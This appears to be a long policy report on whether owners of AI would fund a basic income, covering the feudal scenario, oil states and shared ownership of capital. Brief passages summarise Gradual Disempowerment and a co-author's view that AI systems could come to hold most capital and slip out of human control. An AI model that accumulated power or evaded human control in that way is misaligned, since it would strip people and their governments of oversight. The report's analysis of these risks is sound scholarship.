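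Total sales are $300 billion, and the general public buys nothing. Ana spends her income on electricity for her factories and on a treatment that might let her live to 120. Ben buys new drilling machines and a yacht. All three owners still have customers, and the economy can grow as long as they want more than they have. If Carla decides she has enough and stops spending, Ana and Ben lose sales, which is the problem of unspent savings again.

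If the owners of AI gave money to a million people who own nothing and whose work nobody needs, those people would spend it on food and clothes. The owners' machines would have to make these goods, using energy and materials that could have gone into yachts and laboratories. The people would have nothing to offer in return that the owners couldn't already make for themselves.

Some companies already sell mainly to businesses and governments rather than to consumers. Nvidia sells most of its chips to companies that build data centres, and armies buy drones and software. The essay *When AIs become consumers* goes further and describes technology companies that sell energy, memory and computing power to AI agents, which pay with what they earn from working for other companies.

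Most of these sales still depend indirectly on households. A bank rents computing power because it has depositors and borrowers. Dollars & Sense describes technology companies that invest in AI start-ups by giving them cloud computing credits, which the start-ups then use to buy the same companies' services. The companies gain revenue on paper, but the investment pays off only if someone eventually wants what the start-ups make. Ana, Ben and Carla are different because they want the yachts and treatments for themselves.

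Many of today's owners would also lose a lot on the way to such an economy. Meta gets nearly all its revenue from advertising, and advertisers won't pay much to reach people who have no money. Shops, airlines and phone makers would lose sales too. Owners of AI don't need mass customers in principle, but much of their present wealth comes from those customers. This is the best reason to think the owners might pay to keep them.

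### Where a taxed dollar goes

A shopkeeper who gives a passer-by $10 to spend in the shop gets the $10 back but loses $10 worth of groceries. The same objection applies to the claim that a basic income would pay for itself through higher sales, and to the story that Henry Ford raised wages so that his workers could buy his cars. If the government taxes owners a dollar and gives it to the public, the owners get back at most a dollar in sales, and only part of that is profit.

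For a single owner, the return is:

profit from each dollar of tax = part that recipients spend × owner's share of those sales × profit margin

Suppose people spend 90 cents of each dollar that the owners of AI give them, and firms keep 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit. The owners as a group get back 36 cents of each dollar they give. A company that makes 5 percent of the sales gets back less than 2 cents of each dollar it gives, so it would not make such payments voluntarily.

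This leaves out what happens to the other 60 cents, which matters when factories are idle. Suppose the 60 cents go to workers, and only the owners save. The first dollar of sales brings 40 cents of profit. The workers spend their 60 cents, which brings another 24 cents of profit, the next round of spending brings 14 cents, and so on. In total, sales rise by $2.50 and profits by $1, so the owners recover exactly what they paid in tax. In the example at the start of the report, a $50 million basic income likewise cost the owners nothing.

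Owners could gain overall from a basic income if busier factories led them to invest more, because owners buy new machines from one another. They could also gain for a while if the government borrowed the money instead of taxing them. In a deep slump, owners may therefore have little reason to oppose a basic income and some reason to want one. When factories are already busy, however, owners lose goods they could have used themselves.

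An owner can still profit from a basic income if it pays little of the tax and makes many of the sales. Suppose a basic income costs $100 billion and recipients spend all of it. A supermarket chain that pays $1 billion in tax and makes $10 billion of the extra sales, at a margin of 20 percent, earns $2 billion, which is $1 billion more than its tax. A chip designer that pays $20 billion in tax and sells nothing to households loses the full $20 billion. The supermarket chain might well lobby for a basic income, so long as the chip designer has to help pay for it.

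### Saint-Paul's model of divided owners

*Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) is the most careful study of this conflict. Saint-Paul models the owners, or "oligarchs", as holding all the political power and asks whether they would tax themselves to keep their customers.

People in the model buy goods in a fixed order, called a hierarchy of needs. Everyone buys one unit of the most basic good, then one unit of the next, until their money runs out. Bread comes early in the order and a family car much later. Necessities are the goods everyone can afford without help. Luxuries here are goods that a comfortable middle class buys, such as cars and foreign holidays, rather than yachts.

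Anyone can make any good by an old method. For each good, one owner also has a modern method that needs less labour per unit but requires the same team of skilled staff however much the firm sells. The owner charges just what the old method would cost, so nobody can undercut the price, and keeps the difference. When AI replaces the skilled staff, each owner saves money, but the middle class disappears because skilled people now earn no more than anyone else.

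With AI in use, each person has the same labour income plus any basic income, which a tax on profits pays for. The range of goods that people can afford, and that firms therefore mass-produce, is:

range of goods = labour income ÷ (old cost × (1 − tax rate) + new cost × tax rate)

Suppose labour income is 1, and each good costs 1 to make by the old method and 0.2 by the new one. Without a tax, people can afford a range of 1, and each good earns its owner 0.8. The units are arbitrary, so a range of 1 could stand for a hundred different products.

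A 50 percent tax on those profits first raises 0.40, which the government pays out as a basic income. People spend it on goods they couldn't afford before, and the makers of those goods earn profits of 0.32. The government collects half of that and pays it out too. After all the rounds of taxing and spending, the basic income is 0.67 and the range of goods is 1.67.

| Tax on profits | Basic income | Range of goods | After-tax profit on each good | Total after-tax profit |
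|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 1.50 | 2.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Every increase in the tax enlarges the market, but a 50 percent tax lowers the owners' total after-tax profit from 0.80 to 0.67. Their pre-tax profit rises by 0.53, or 80 cents for each dollar of tax. The other 20 cents covers the cost of making the extra goods, so the circularity objection holds exactly in this model.

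A basic income makes the owners poorer as a group, but some of them gain. At a 50 percent tax, makers of necessities together lose 0.40, while the owners whose goods people can now afford gain 0.27. A carmaker can therefore want a basic income for purely selfish reasons.

#### When one owner decides

Saint-Paul first supposes that a single owner sets policy. A baker would choose no tax, because everybody buys bread anyway. A carmaker whose product stands at 1.6 in the hierarchy would choose a tax of about 47 percent, the lowest rate at which people can afford a car. Any higher rate would only reduce the profit on each car.

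The government may not be able to collect that much. If owners can hide or move so much of their profits that the highest workable tax rate is 40 percent, people can afford goods only up to 1.47, and the carmaker sells nothing. The carmaker may then prefer a ban on AI, which would keep skilled workers in their jobs and earning enough to buy cars. Saint-Paul calls this policy post-Fordism.

The next table compares the choices. The figures for the ban are illustrative, because Saint-Paul's argument uses symbols rather than numbers. They are based on an example in which, without AI, the skilled half of the population earns 1.6 and the other half earns 1.

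| Policy | Baker's profit | Carmaker's profit | All owners' profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no tax | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| AI, 40% tax | 0.48 | 0 | 0.71 |
| AI, 47% tax | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Ban on AI | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.74 |

With AI and a large enough basic income, the carmaker sells to everyone and earns twice as much as it would under a ban, when it would sell only to the skilled half of the population and have to pay its own skilled staff. An owner in this position would therefore prefer the basic income, and would support a ban only if the government couldn't collect enough tax.

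Whether the owners would choose a basic income depends on which owner decides. If all the owners in business before AI had one vote each, the middle one in this example would make a good at 0.8 in the hierarchy. Everyone can already afford that good, so the vote would go against a basic income. Saint-Paul suggests that a deciding owner further up the hierarchy could represent a society in which workers have more influence, because workers also want policies that let them buy more. In that case, a basic income would result as much from the workers' power as from the owners' interest in sales.

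#### When owners bid for influence

Saint-Paul then supposes that owners offer money to a policymaker who takes the highest total bid. Makers of necessities are 0.19 better off with untaxed AI than with a ban, so they can offer up to 0.19 for it. Makers of luxuries would lose 0.13, so they can offer at most that much to stop it. The policymaker therefore allows AI, and the luxury firms close.

If the owners expect a high tax once AI arrives, the two sides partly switch. At a 40 percent tax, the baker earns 0.48 with AI and 0.61 with a ban, so the baker would pay to keep AI out. Owners whose goods the basic income makes affordable would pay to let it in. In this example, the ban wins whenever the expected tax is above about 29 percent. Public pressure for a basic income could therefore turn some of the richest owners against AI.

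When the owners can also bid over the tax rate, the result is no basic income. Each owner bids according to what a policy is worth to them, so the policy with the highest total profit wins. The first table shows that total profit is always highest when the tax is zero. Saint-Paul concludes that the economy would then mass-produce only necessities and have no middle class.

Owners may also want to keep their companies alive for reasons other than profit. If each owner values staying in business at 0.15, the total value of a ban rises to 0.98, because a ban keeps a range of 1.6 goods in production. Untaxed AI is worth 0.95, and AI with a 47 percent tax is worth 0.92. In this model, owners' attachment to their firms can be enough to stop AI, but it would have to be stronger to make a basic income their best choice.

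#### How far to trust the model

In Saint-Paul's model, everyone still has work. AI replaces only skilled staff, and the people who don't make mass-market goods make things for the owners by the old method. The model applies to a country where the middle class has fallen to the level of the poorest workers, but hardly to one where human work is worth nothing. If human work were worth nothing, the owners would lose less by ignoring the public, since they wouldn't need its labour either.

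Assuming that each owner has a single product probably makes a basic income look more attractive to owners than it would be. Many rich people own small parts of hundreds of companies through investment funds. Such an investor gains when the carmaker survives but loses more on the bakers, so the relevant column of the table is the last one, where the basic income ranks last. Founders with most of their fortune in one company are closer to the owners Saint-Paul describes.

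The proposals of two billionaires fit the model fairly well, but two people are a very small sample. Elon Musk, who sells cars and hopes to sell household robots, wants large federal checks for everyone, though he gives unemployment as the reason, not sales. Jeff Bezos, who founded a company that sells many everyday goods, suggests something much smaller. According to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026), he would exempt the bottom half of earners from federal income tax, which would not help a person with no earnings.

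### Fear, elections and generosity

Owners might pay for a basic income even if the extra sales didn't cover the cost, because they fear what people without one would do. Suppose an owner worth $100 billion sees a 10 percent chance of losing half of it to riots or confiscation over the next decade. The expected loss is $5 billion. If paying $3 billion towards a basic income cut the risk to 2 percent, the expected loss would fall to $1 billion, and the owner would be $1 billion better off on average.

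The same reasoning can favour other kinds of protection. If spending $1 billion on guards, surveillance and a house in another country cut the risk to 3 percent, the owner would be $2.5 billion ahead and would choose that instead. Owners who pay out of fear also have a reason to pay only enough to keep the peace, and to let other owners pay if they can. An owner who moved capital abroad to escape the tax, a risk Growiec and colleagues also point out, could still sell to people whose basic income other owners paid for.

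The owners of AI might also support a basic income because it could make automation more acceptable. The LPE Project, a network of scholars who study law and political economy, warns that companies may feel free to automate more aggressively if the state compensates the people who lose from automation. An AI company could have this motive even if it sells only to other businesses and doesn't care whether the public can afford anything. Such a company would gain most if the compensation came from general taxation rather than a tax on AI.

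Elections can make the owners' preferences matter less. The Citigroup strategists expected an eventual backlash against plutonomy, because low-paid workers have little economic power but the same vote as the rich. They thought voters would put up with inequality for as long as enough of them were getting richer or hoped to. If AI took away both their income and their hope of getting richer, voters could impose a tax that owners didn't want, and some owners might offer a modest basic income early to avoid a larger bill later. How long citizens could enforce such an arrangement depends on how much power they keep once employers no longer need their work.

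OpenAI's proposals of April 2026 might be an offer of this kind. Axios reports that they included a public wealth fund, a four-day week, and taxes on automated labour and on the returns from AI. Some experts doubt that people who spent decades fighting higher taxes would accept them on the necessary scale. In Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income*, the economist Jesse Rothstein says that the only way to fund a basic income is to tax the owners of the machines massively, and calls it "a nice surprise" that Musk is asking for one. The companies can propose a tax without paying anything, so the test will be what they lobby for when a legislature votes on it.

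Finally, some owners may not want other people to be poor. Helping them would take less generosity as the owners got richer. If AI raised the owners' income to $100 trillion a year, a $30,000 basic income for every American would cost them about a tenth of it, and they would still be richer than anyone has ever been.

But the economist Ioana Marinescu told Fortune (2026) that technology billionaires may become less interested in parting with their money as their fortunes grow.

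## The feudal scenario and the power of people who live on transfers

Suppose a government taxes the owners of AI and pays everyone a comfortable income. People could live well without jobs, but they would depend on money they couldn't replace if it stopped. In the feudal scenario, that money comes from a few owners who receive most of the income, or from a state those owners control. People who fear the scenario and people who dismiss it mostly disagree about whether the recipients could prevent the payments from being cut or stopped.

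### Whether "feudal" is the right word

A medieval lord depended on his serfs and knights. Serfs worked the lord's fields in return for plots of their own to farm and some protection. Knights held land in exchange for military service. The bargain was harsh, but the lord would lose his harvest if his peasants ran away and could lose his land without knights.

The Black Death showed how much feudal lords depended on their labourers. It killed between a third and a half of England's people in 1348 and 1349. Parliament tried to hold wages down, but the surviving labourers could leave for a lord who paid more, and serfdom mostly faded over the next two centuries. If half the people living on a basic income died, the owners of AI would lose no output and their taxes would fall. In this respect the scenario would be worse than feudalism, even if the recipients were far richer than any serf.

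In *Technofeudalism* (2023), the economist Yanis Varoufakis argues that companies such as Amazon and Facebook already behave like feudal lords, because they charge businesses for access to customers and profit from what users post and click on for free. This differs from the feudal scenario because these companies need their users. Facebook would be worth very little if everyone left, whereas an owner of AI who sells to other owners could ignore most people.

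The scenario also differs from ordinary inequality, which can be severe without it. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, argues that American wealth is already far more concentrated than in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century, and that AI will do more harm now than it would have done in the more equal 1950s. Yet most Americans still earn their living. In two countries, the richest 1 percent could receive half of all income, while the other half goes to nurses, drivers and engineers as wages in the first country and to the public as government payments in the second. The usual inequality statistics would be the same, but only people in the first country could go on strike, or look for other work if their income stopped.

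### From Meade's butlers to the permanent underclass

The economist James Meade described an early version of the scenario in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964). He asked what people would do when output per hour was extremely high but nearly all of it went to a few property owners. His model was Mauritius, then a poor island where a few families owned the big sugar estates and labour was so plentiful that an efficient wage would have been very low. He feared that automation could turn Britain into "a wealthy edition of Mauritius".

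Meade also had a formula for how quickly this could happen:

a group's share of income = its share of property income × property's share of all income + its share of earnings × earnings' share of all income

In 1959, the 5 percent of British people with the highest incomes received about 66 percent of property income but only 17 percent of earnings. For the top 1 percent, the figures were 47 and 6 percent. The first two rows of the table are Meade's. The other rows show what his formula gives for larger falls in earnings if ownership stays the same.

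| Earnings' share of all income | Top 1 percent's share of income | Top 5 percent's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 12% | 24% |
| 75% | 16% | 29% |
| 40% | 31% | 46% |
| 5% | 45% | 64% |

Income in this table concentrates because it shifts from people's ability to work, which they own fairly equally, to assets they own very unequally. This happens even if nobody becomes greedier or buys out a neighbour.

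People still have jobs in Meade's future. The automated industries need few workers, so wages fall until the rich can afford crowds of "butlers, footmen, kitchen maids, and other hangers-on". He called this the Brave New Capitalists' Paradise and found it hideous. These servants are closer to real feudal dependants than people on a basic income would be, because the rich want their services. *On Citizen’s Income and related topics*, a compilation, describes Meade as one of the century's most distinguished supporters of a basic income. But he did not think payments alone were enough, since they would leave property as unequal as before.

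In his essay *Four Futures* (2011), Peter Frase assumes that machines can do all the work, so nobody needs servants. He describes four futures, which differ in whether resources are plentiful and whether people are equal. Two of these futures are unequal. In one of them, "rentism", resources are plentiful and a machine can make anything people want, but the law requires them to pay the owner of the design. Even making a cup of tea requires a licence fee. A few people still find work as designers, marketers, lawyers and guards, but most can't earn enough to pay the fees, so the problem of lost customers returns. Frase thinks the owners might have to hand out a guaranteed income to keep the system going.

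In "exterminism", energy and materials are too scarce for everyone to live as the rich do. The rich no longer need the poor, who become "merely a danger and an inconvenience", in a phrase Szetela quotes from Frase's later book on the same theme. Payments could keep the peace for a while, but *Four Futures* suggests that they would encourage people to demand more. The rich might then retreat behind walls and eventually kill the people outside. Frase offers these futures as extreme types, not forecasts. Exterminism depends heavily on scarcity, because owners with plenty of energy and land could feed everyone while giving up very little, and would have much less reason to fear the poor.

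By 2025, people in Silicon Valley were discussing a "permanent underclass". City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* quotes the writer Jasmine Sun, who reports that many people in the AI industry think "the median person is screwed". They believe that everyone has a few years to build wealth before machines replace human labour, after which people will stay in whatever class they have reached. Sun adds that most economists and AI experts don't expect this. Rushing to build wealth can't help most people anyway, because if everybody buys shares, prices go up and those who started with the most money still end up with the most shares.

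### How ownership could concentrate and stay concentrated

The most careful defence of the fear that class positions will freeze is Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025). It starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because a worker can use only so many hammers. As owners accumulated capital, each machine earned less and workers became more valuable, which limited the owners' share of the economy's income. If robots can use the hammers, more capital no longer needs more workers, and the limit disappears.

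Ownership is already very unequal, especially ownership of the assets that AI would make more productive. Trammell and Patel report that the wealthiest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares held by households, the next 9 percent own 39 percent, and the poorer half own 1 percent. Many poorer families own a house, but an ordinary house in Kansas City would be of no use in robot production. If all income were distributed in proportion to share ownership, and average income rose fivefold to $470,000 a year, the poorer half would receive only about $9,400 each on average.

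Differences in saving could widen the gap further. Suppose one family has $500,000, earns 8 percent a year and spends three-quarters of that, or $30,000. Another has $500 million, earns 10 percent because it can invest in private companies, and spends a tenth of its income. The first family's wealth grows by 2 percent a year and the second's by 9 percent. After 30 years, the first family's wealth has grown to about $900,000 and the second's to $6.6 billion. The second family started out 1,000 times as rich as the first and ends up more than 7,000 times as rich.

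Fortunes don't usually grow like this for long, because heirs waste them and new entrepreneurs overtake old families. Trammell and Patel expect both checks to weaken. If AI systems invent the products and run the companies, a clever person without money can't found the next giant firm. Wealthy families can put their money in trusts that stop their grandchildren from spending it. Small investors may also be shut out, because the share of American corporate capital in private companies rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

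Poor countries usually catch up by importing machines that make their plentiful labour more productive. If labour adds nothing, they would lose this route, and each country's income would depend on the capital it already has.

#### What the critics dispute

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income may rise a lot but doubts that it will reach 100 percent. That would require human work to be worthless everywhere, or capital to stay profitable however much of it people accumulate. The second condition is hard to meet because AI equipment goes out of date quickly. If a $100,000 robot loses 30 percent of its value each year and investors want a return of 3 percent, the robot has to earn $33,000 a year. Each extra robot probably earns a little less than the one before. Once the next robot would earn less than $33,000, owners stop increasing the number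 of robots, and workers may still receive 20 or 30 percent of income.

This is a good objection to the claim that labour's share must fall to zero, but the feudal scenario could happen without so large a fall. In Meade's table, the top 5 percent already receive nearly half of all income when earnings make up 40 percent of it. Equipment also loses value because its replacements are better, so the economy's machines could become far more capable while their total price barely rose.

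Trammell and Patel want a progressive tax on capital in every country. Albrecht also objects to this remedy, arguing that if investors insist on a certain return after tax, the tax makes them build fewer machines, and the remaining workers earn less because they have less equipment. This is a serious problem during the decades when most people still earn wages. It matters much less to someone whose wage has already fallen to almost nothing and who would receive a share of the tax.

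In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson questions why ownership should matter, arguing that if robots can do everything, everyone can have everything. He accepts that people may still envy those who have more, but he expects them to keep paying for human company, art and conversation. He also finds it strange to imagine machines this capable still obeying humans and today's property laws.

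Thompson may be right about comfort, but robots that can make enough for everyone will do so only if whoever directs them wants that. If his doubts about property law are justified, recipients are also less secure, because a law that can't protect the owners' shares might not protect a basic income either.

### The argument that power follows usefulness

Two works try to explain why people without jobs might lose their influence. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series The Intelligence Curse (2025) is about the incentives of governments and companies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system deciding to seize power. The argument they share has three steps:

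1. Rulers share wealth and power with people whose work, taxes or military service they need.
2. AI ends that need.
3. Payments to everyone else then last only as long as those in control want them to.

#### Why rulers share

Suppose it costs a government $150,000 to educate a child, and the education raises the taxes that child pays over a lifetime by $400,000. Even a ruler who cares only about money will build schools. If AI does the work, the extra tax disappears, and the same ruler will buy servers instead. The Intelligence Curse applies this reasoning to roads, courts and social safety nets, and to the high pay and free meals that technology companies offer skilled staff.

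Military technology has had similar effects. The Intelligence Curse cites research on the ancient world, where bronze was so scarce that only a small class of chariot-riding warriors had bronze weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men. Power then became less centralized, and economic inequality fell.

But rulers don't always share with people they need. American planters needed enslaved workers and gave them almost nothing. Labour was scarce in both England and much of eastern Europe in the centuries after the Black Death, yet eastern lords tied peasants more tightly to the land. People gain from being needed only if they can leave, fight or refuse to work. The first step is therefore too simple, but correcting it doesn't help people whom rulers don't need, because they have nothing to withhold.

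#### How AI could end the need

Kulveit and colleagues think elections matter less than the many ways a state relies on its people. Workers pay most of the taxes. Officials interpret the rules and can be slow to carry them out. Soldiers and police officers have families among the public and can refuse to shoot.

South Korea showed in December 2024 how important such refusals can be. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back, which armed drones presumably would not have done, and within hours 190 lawmakers got into the building and voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who had carried out their orders only half-heartedly.

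These kinds of dependence may not disappear at the same time. Software could replace accountants and tax officials years before machines could replace a police force. A government might then rely on taxing AI companies while still relying on human soldiers, which would give voters some time to protect their position. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Slower progress would give people more time to notice the change, although they might not agree on how to respond.

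#### Whether the payments would last

A government could let a basic income lose buying power without voting to cut it. Suppose a tenant receives $30,000 a year and spends $12,000 of it on rent. Data centres and rich buyers compete for land, and rents rise by 4 percent a year. But AI makes most goods cheaper, so average prices stay flat, and a payment linked to average prices stays at $30,000. After 20 years, the tenant pays $26,300 in rent and has $3,700 left for everything else.

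In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps thanks to a basic income, but have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, the worse outcome, they can no longer get necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials.

Governments that want to pay more may also fear falling behind other countries. Suppose two countries start with equal stocks of AI and robots. One country's stock grows by 20 percent a year, while the other country taxes the owners to pay for a basic income and its stock grows by 15 percent. After 20 years, the first country's stock will be 2.3 times as large as the second's. The Intelligence Curse predicts that such competition will discourage governments from paying a basic income at all. The pressure is real, but rich countries have paid for pensions and health care for decades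 while competing with countries that spend far less on them.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They argue that redistribution should get easier as long as democracy lasts, because a government will no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. They also suggest that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as make them. AI may help ordinary people build dangerous weapons, and the rich might have to listen to people who could do great damage. They compare this to people who no longer do physical work going to the gym to stay fit.

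This is a rather alarming basis for democracy. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied in the comments under the essay that engineered diseases threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If the threat worked, the state would have a strong reason to control or shrink a population that could carry it out. Trammell and Patel's comparison with exercise is more convincing if people build peaceful forms of power, such as courts that can stop a payment cut, before they lose the power that comes from work.

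In the same reply, the co-author questions whether human owners would stay in charge. New kinds of capital might appear too fast for people to understand what they were buying, and AI systems would know more about these assets than human investors would. The co-author therefore expects AI systems to end up with most of the capital. In the feudal scenario, by contrast, the lords are still human, and other people can at least try to persuade or outvote them.

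### What oil states show

Some governments already get most of their revenue from something other than their people's work, usually oil. Political scientists call these rentier states. The Intelligence Curse compares AI profits to oil revenue because both could free a government from needing to tax its citizens' earnings.

The best-known test of this idea is Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and region. He found some support for three explanations, which are that oil lets governments keep taxes low and buy support, that it pays for police and soldiers, and that it brings in money without the schooling and specialized jobs that help people organize.

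Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil countries might have been undemocratic even without oil, for reasons that a comparison between countries can miss. Haber and Menaldo therefore used data going back to the nineteenth century to see whether individual countries became less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such pattern, and in some tests resources seemed to help democracy.

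In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross offered a way to reconcile the results. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from developing countries' oil. Then governments nationalized the industry and took the money. Andersen and Ross found that oil made a transition to democracy less likely only after that change. If they are right, oil harms democracy when the government controls the revenue.

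Supporters of a basic income face a dilemma. A government that taxed AI heavily enough to support everyone would rely on a few companies for its money, much as an oil state relies on oil. If it left the profits untaxed, the owners would hold the power instead. The Intelligence Curse suggests watching where governments get their revenue. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

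#### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and the Gulf monarchies

Oil states differ greatly in how they treat their people. The Intelligence Curse quotes a comparison of two countries by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country had a single ruler for decades and received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
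| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 (infant deaths for Equatorial Guinea) | 159 | 263 |
| The same measure, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Who benefited from the oil money | Much of the population, through public services | Mainly the president's circle |

Eibl and Hertog think rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion in the south until the mid-1970s and spent heavily on public services. The Intelligence Curse objects that a ruler can take such concessions back, and that AI surveillance and drones would make a revolt much less threatening. But Oman's services have outlasted the rebellion by about half a century. Once people expect a school or a clinic, closing it may be risky even without an armed rebellion.

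Kuwait has come close to paying its citizens a basic income. In 2011, while protests spread through the Arab world, its emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, then worth about $3,500, and over a year of free basic food. The foreign workers who made up about two-thirds of the population got nothing. The emir suspended the elected parliament in 2024. Most Kuwaitis remain well off, but the government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, which many relied on for public benefits.

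Bahrain is a closer parallel to a state with automated police. Its Sunni rulers have recruited many members of their security forces from other countries, so they have few ties to the mostly Shia public. When large crowds demanded political reform in 2011, the government crushed the protests with help from Saudi and Emirati forces.

#### Norway

Norway has oil wealth and one of the world's strongest democracies. The Intelligence Curse puts its sovereign wealth fund at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. The government aims to spend about 3 percent of the fund a year, or roughly $9,000 for each Norwegian.

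Norway succeeded partly because it had been a stable democracy for over 60 years, with honest officials and independent courts, by the time companies found large oil fields there in 1969. A study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019), which The Intelligence Curse also cites, found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. This is encouraging for Europe and North America, where institutions are much older than AI.

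But Norway's government never stopped needing its people. Most adults work and pay tax, and oil supplies only about 30 percent of state revenue. Norway shows that a democracy can control a huge windfall under these conditions, though no country has yet shown that one can survive when almost nobody works.

### Pensioners and the power of votes

Pensioners are the best evidence against the idea that people lose power when they stop working. In the United States, about three-quarters of citizens aged 65 and over vote in presidential elections, compared with about half of those aged 18 to 24. In May 1981, Ronald Reagan's government proposed cutting pensions for people who retired early, and the Senate voted 96 to 0 against any such sudden cut.

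Transfer payments may give recipients the political power to defend those payments. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell argued that Social Security made older Americans more politically active, because it gave them money, free time and something to defend. Poorer pensioners, who depended on it most, were especially likely to write to politicians or vote with the programme in mind. A basic income could create a similar group that included almost every voter.

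Recipients of other payments have had much less political power. In 1996, Congress replaced the main cash programme for poor families, most of them headed by single mothers, with one that had time limits and work requirements. The number of recipients fell from about 12 million to about 5 million in five years, partly because many mothers found jobs. These families were a small minority, they voted less than average, and many other voters thought they ought to be working. Everyone would receive a basic income, so it would be harder to portray its recipients as a separate group.

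Pensioners also have allies among workers, who have parents on pensions and expect to receive pensions themselves. Most pensioners worked for decades, so other people feel they have earned the money. Workers can strike for better pensions, as French rail workers have done many times. In a country of people on basic incomes, recipients would have far more votes than pensioners have today, but there would be no workers to strike on their behalf.

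Greece's experience shows that voters can't always protect the payments they live on. After 2010, the Greek government could pay its bills only with emergency loans from other European countries and the International Monetary Fund, and the lenders insisted on repeated pension cuts. In July 2015, 61 percent of voters rejected the terms of a new loan in a referendum. The government accepted similar terms about a week later because it was running out of money and had nobody else to borrow from. Voters in a country that depended on a few AI companies might be in the same position if those companies could credibly threaten to leave.

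A country with the data centres on its own soil is in a stronger position than Greece was. It can tax, regulate or seize them, provided that officials, judges and soldiers carry out what voters decide. Owners will try to influence those decisions. If they earned $20 trillion a year, 0.1% of their income would be $20 billion, more than all candidates and groups spent on the 2024 US federal elections. Spending more doesn't always win elections, and owners would have to persuade millions of people to vote for cutting their only income, which seems difficult. Owners could more easily influence a few hundred legislators between elections, or change who is allowed to vote.

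Votes could therefore be enough to protect a basic income if the state keeps acting on them. That makes control of the police and the army more important than whether people have jobs. A democracy could plausibly keep paying a basic income when almost nobody works, if soldiers and judges still answer to elected governments. People could lose the payment even while most still had jobs if a president or a company had sole control of an automated army.

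### Whether the payment would create the underclass

Some critics fear that a basic income would cause the dependence it is supposed to relieve. City Journal argues that AI won't create a permanent underclass, because human wants have no limit and people whose jobs disappear will find other work. But it warns that a generous income paid for by AI could revive the "underclass" that worried Americans in the 1980s. The word then meant people who could work but lived on welfare, in places with high rates of crime, drug use and teenage pregnancy. City Journal argues that government money makes it easier to enter that life and harder to leave it. It favors making workers cheaper to employ, removing barriers to changing jobs and offering some retraining.

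The OpenResearch trial found that cash reduces work somewhat, and a larger, permanent payment might reduce it further. But this effect is much smaller than a culture of idleness would imply, and the Eastern Cherokee's permanent casino payments led to less minor crime among the poorest children.

The old American welfare system also discouraged work in a way that a basic income would not. For much of the 1980s, a mother who received $600 a month and found a job that paid $600 could lose nearly all of her benefit within a few months, so working barely raised her income. With a basic income of $600, she would keep the payment and have $1,200 before tax. Some of the behaviour that critics blamed on welfare culture was a sensible response to those rules.

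City Journal's worry is most reasonable if its forecast about jobs is right. In that case, a young person who could have learned a trade might live on the payment instead and find it hard to start work at 35. If the forecast is wrong, cutting the payment would make that person poorer without creating a job for them.

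## Shared ownership as an alternative

A basic income lasts only as long as the people who control the money keep paying it. Some economists, and lately some AI companies, would rather make everyone a part-owner of the capital that earns the income. Ownership seems safer than a benefit because governments usually find it harder to seize property than to cut payments. How much safer depends on what people own and who can change the rules.

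Growiec and colleagues use the term universal basic capital for schemes that give people a right to a share of capital's income instead of a fixed payment. If capital's income doubles, so does the payment. A basic income would rise only if a legislature voted to raise it or linked it to something that grows. But payments from universal basic capital also fall when profits do.

A state that owns a quarter of a company receives as much as one that taxes its profits at 25 percent, provided the company pays out everything it earns. Ownership brings in more when companies shift profits abroad. Suppose a company earns $10 billion but reports only $1 billion at home. A 25 percent profit tax raises $250 million, while a 25 percent stake gives the state a claim to $2.5 billion, wherever the company reports its profits.

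Shared ownership doesn't remove the need for taxes, though. In Wossnig's simulation, whether a government can afford a basic income depends on how much tax it collects, not on who owns the capital. A government that collects enough can invest its surpluses in shares and build up a public fund. If it collects too little, its debt keeps growing.

### Four ways to share capital

| | Who holds the asset | Who votes the shares | Can people sell their part? | Where it comes from |
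|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | The state | Officials or a board they appoint | No | Oil money, taxes, purchases or new shares |
| Individual capital account | Each person | Usually the firm that manages the investments | Usually, from a certain age | Government deposits and family savings |
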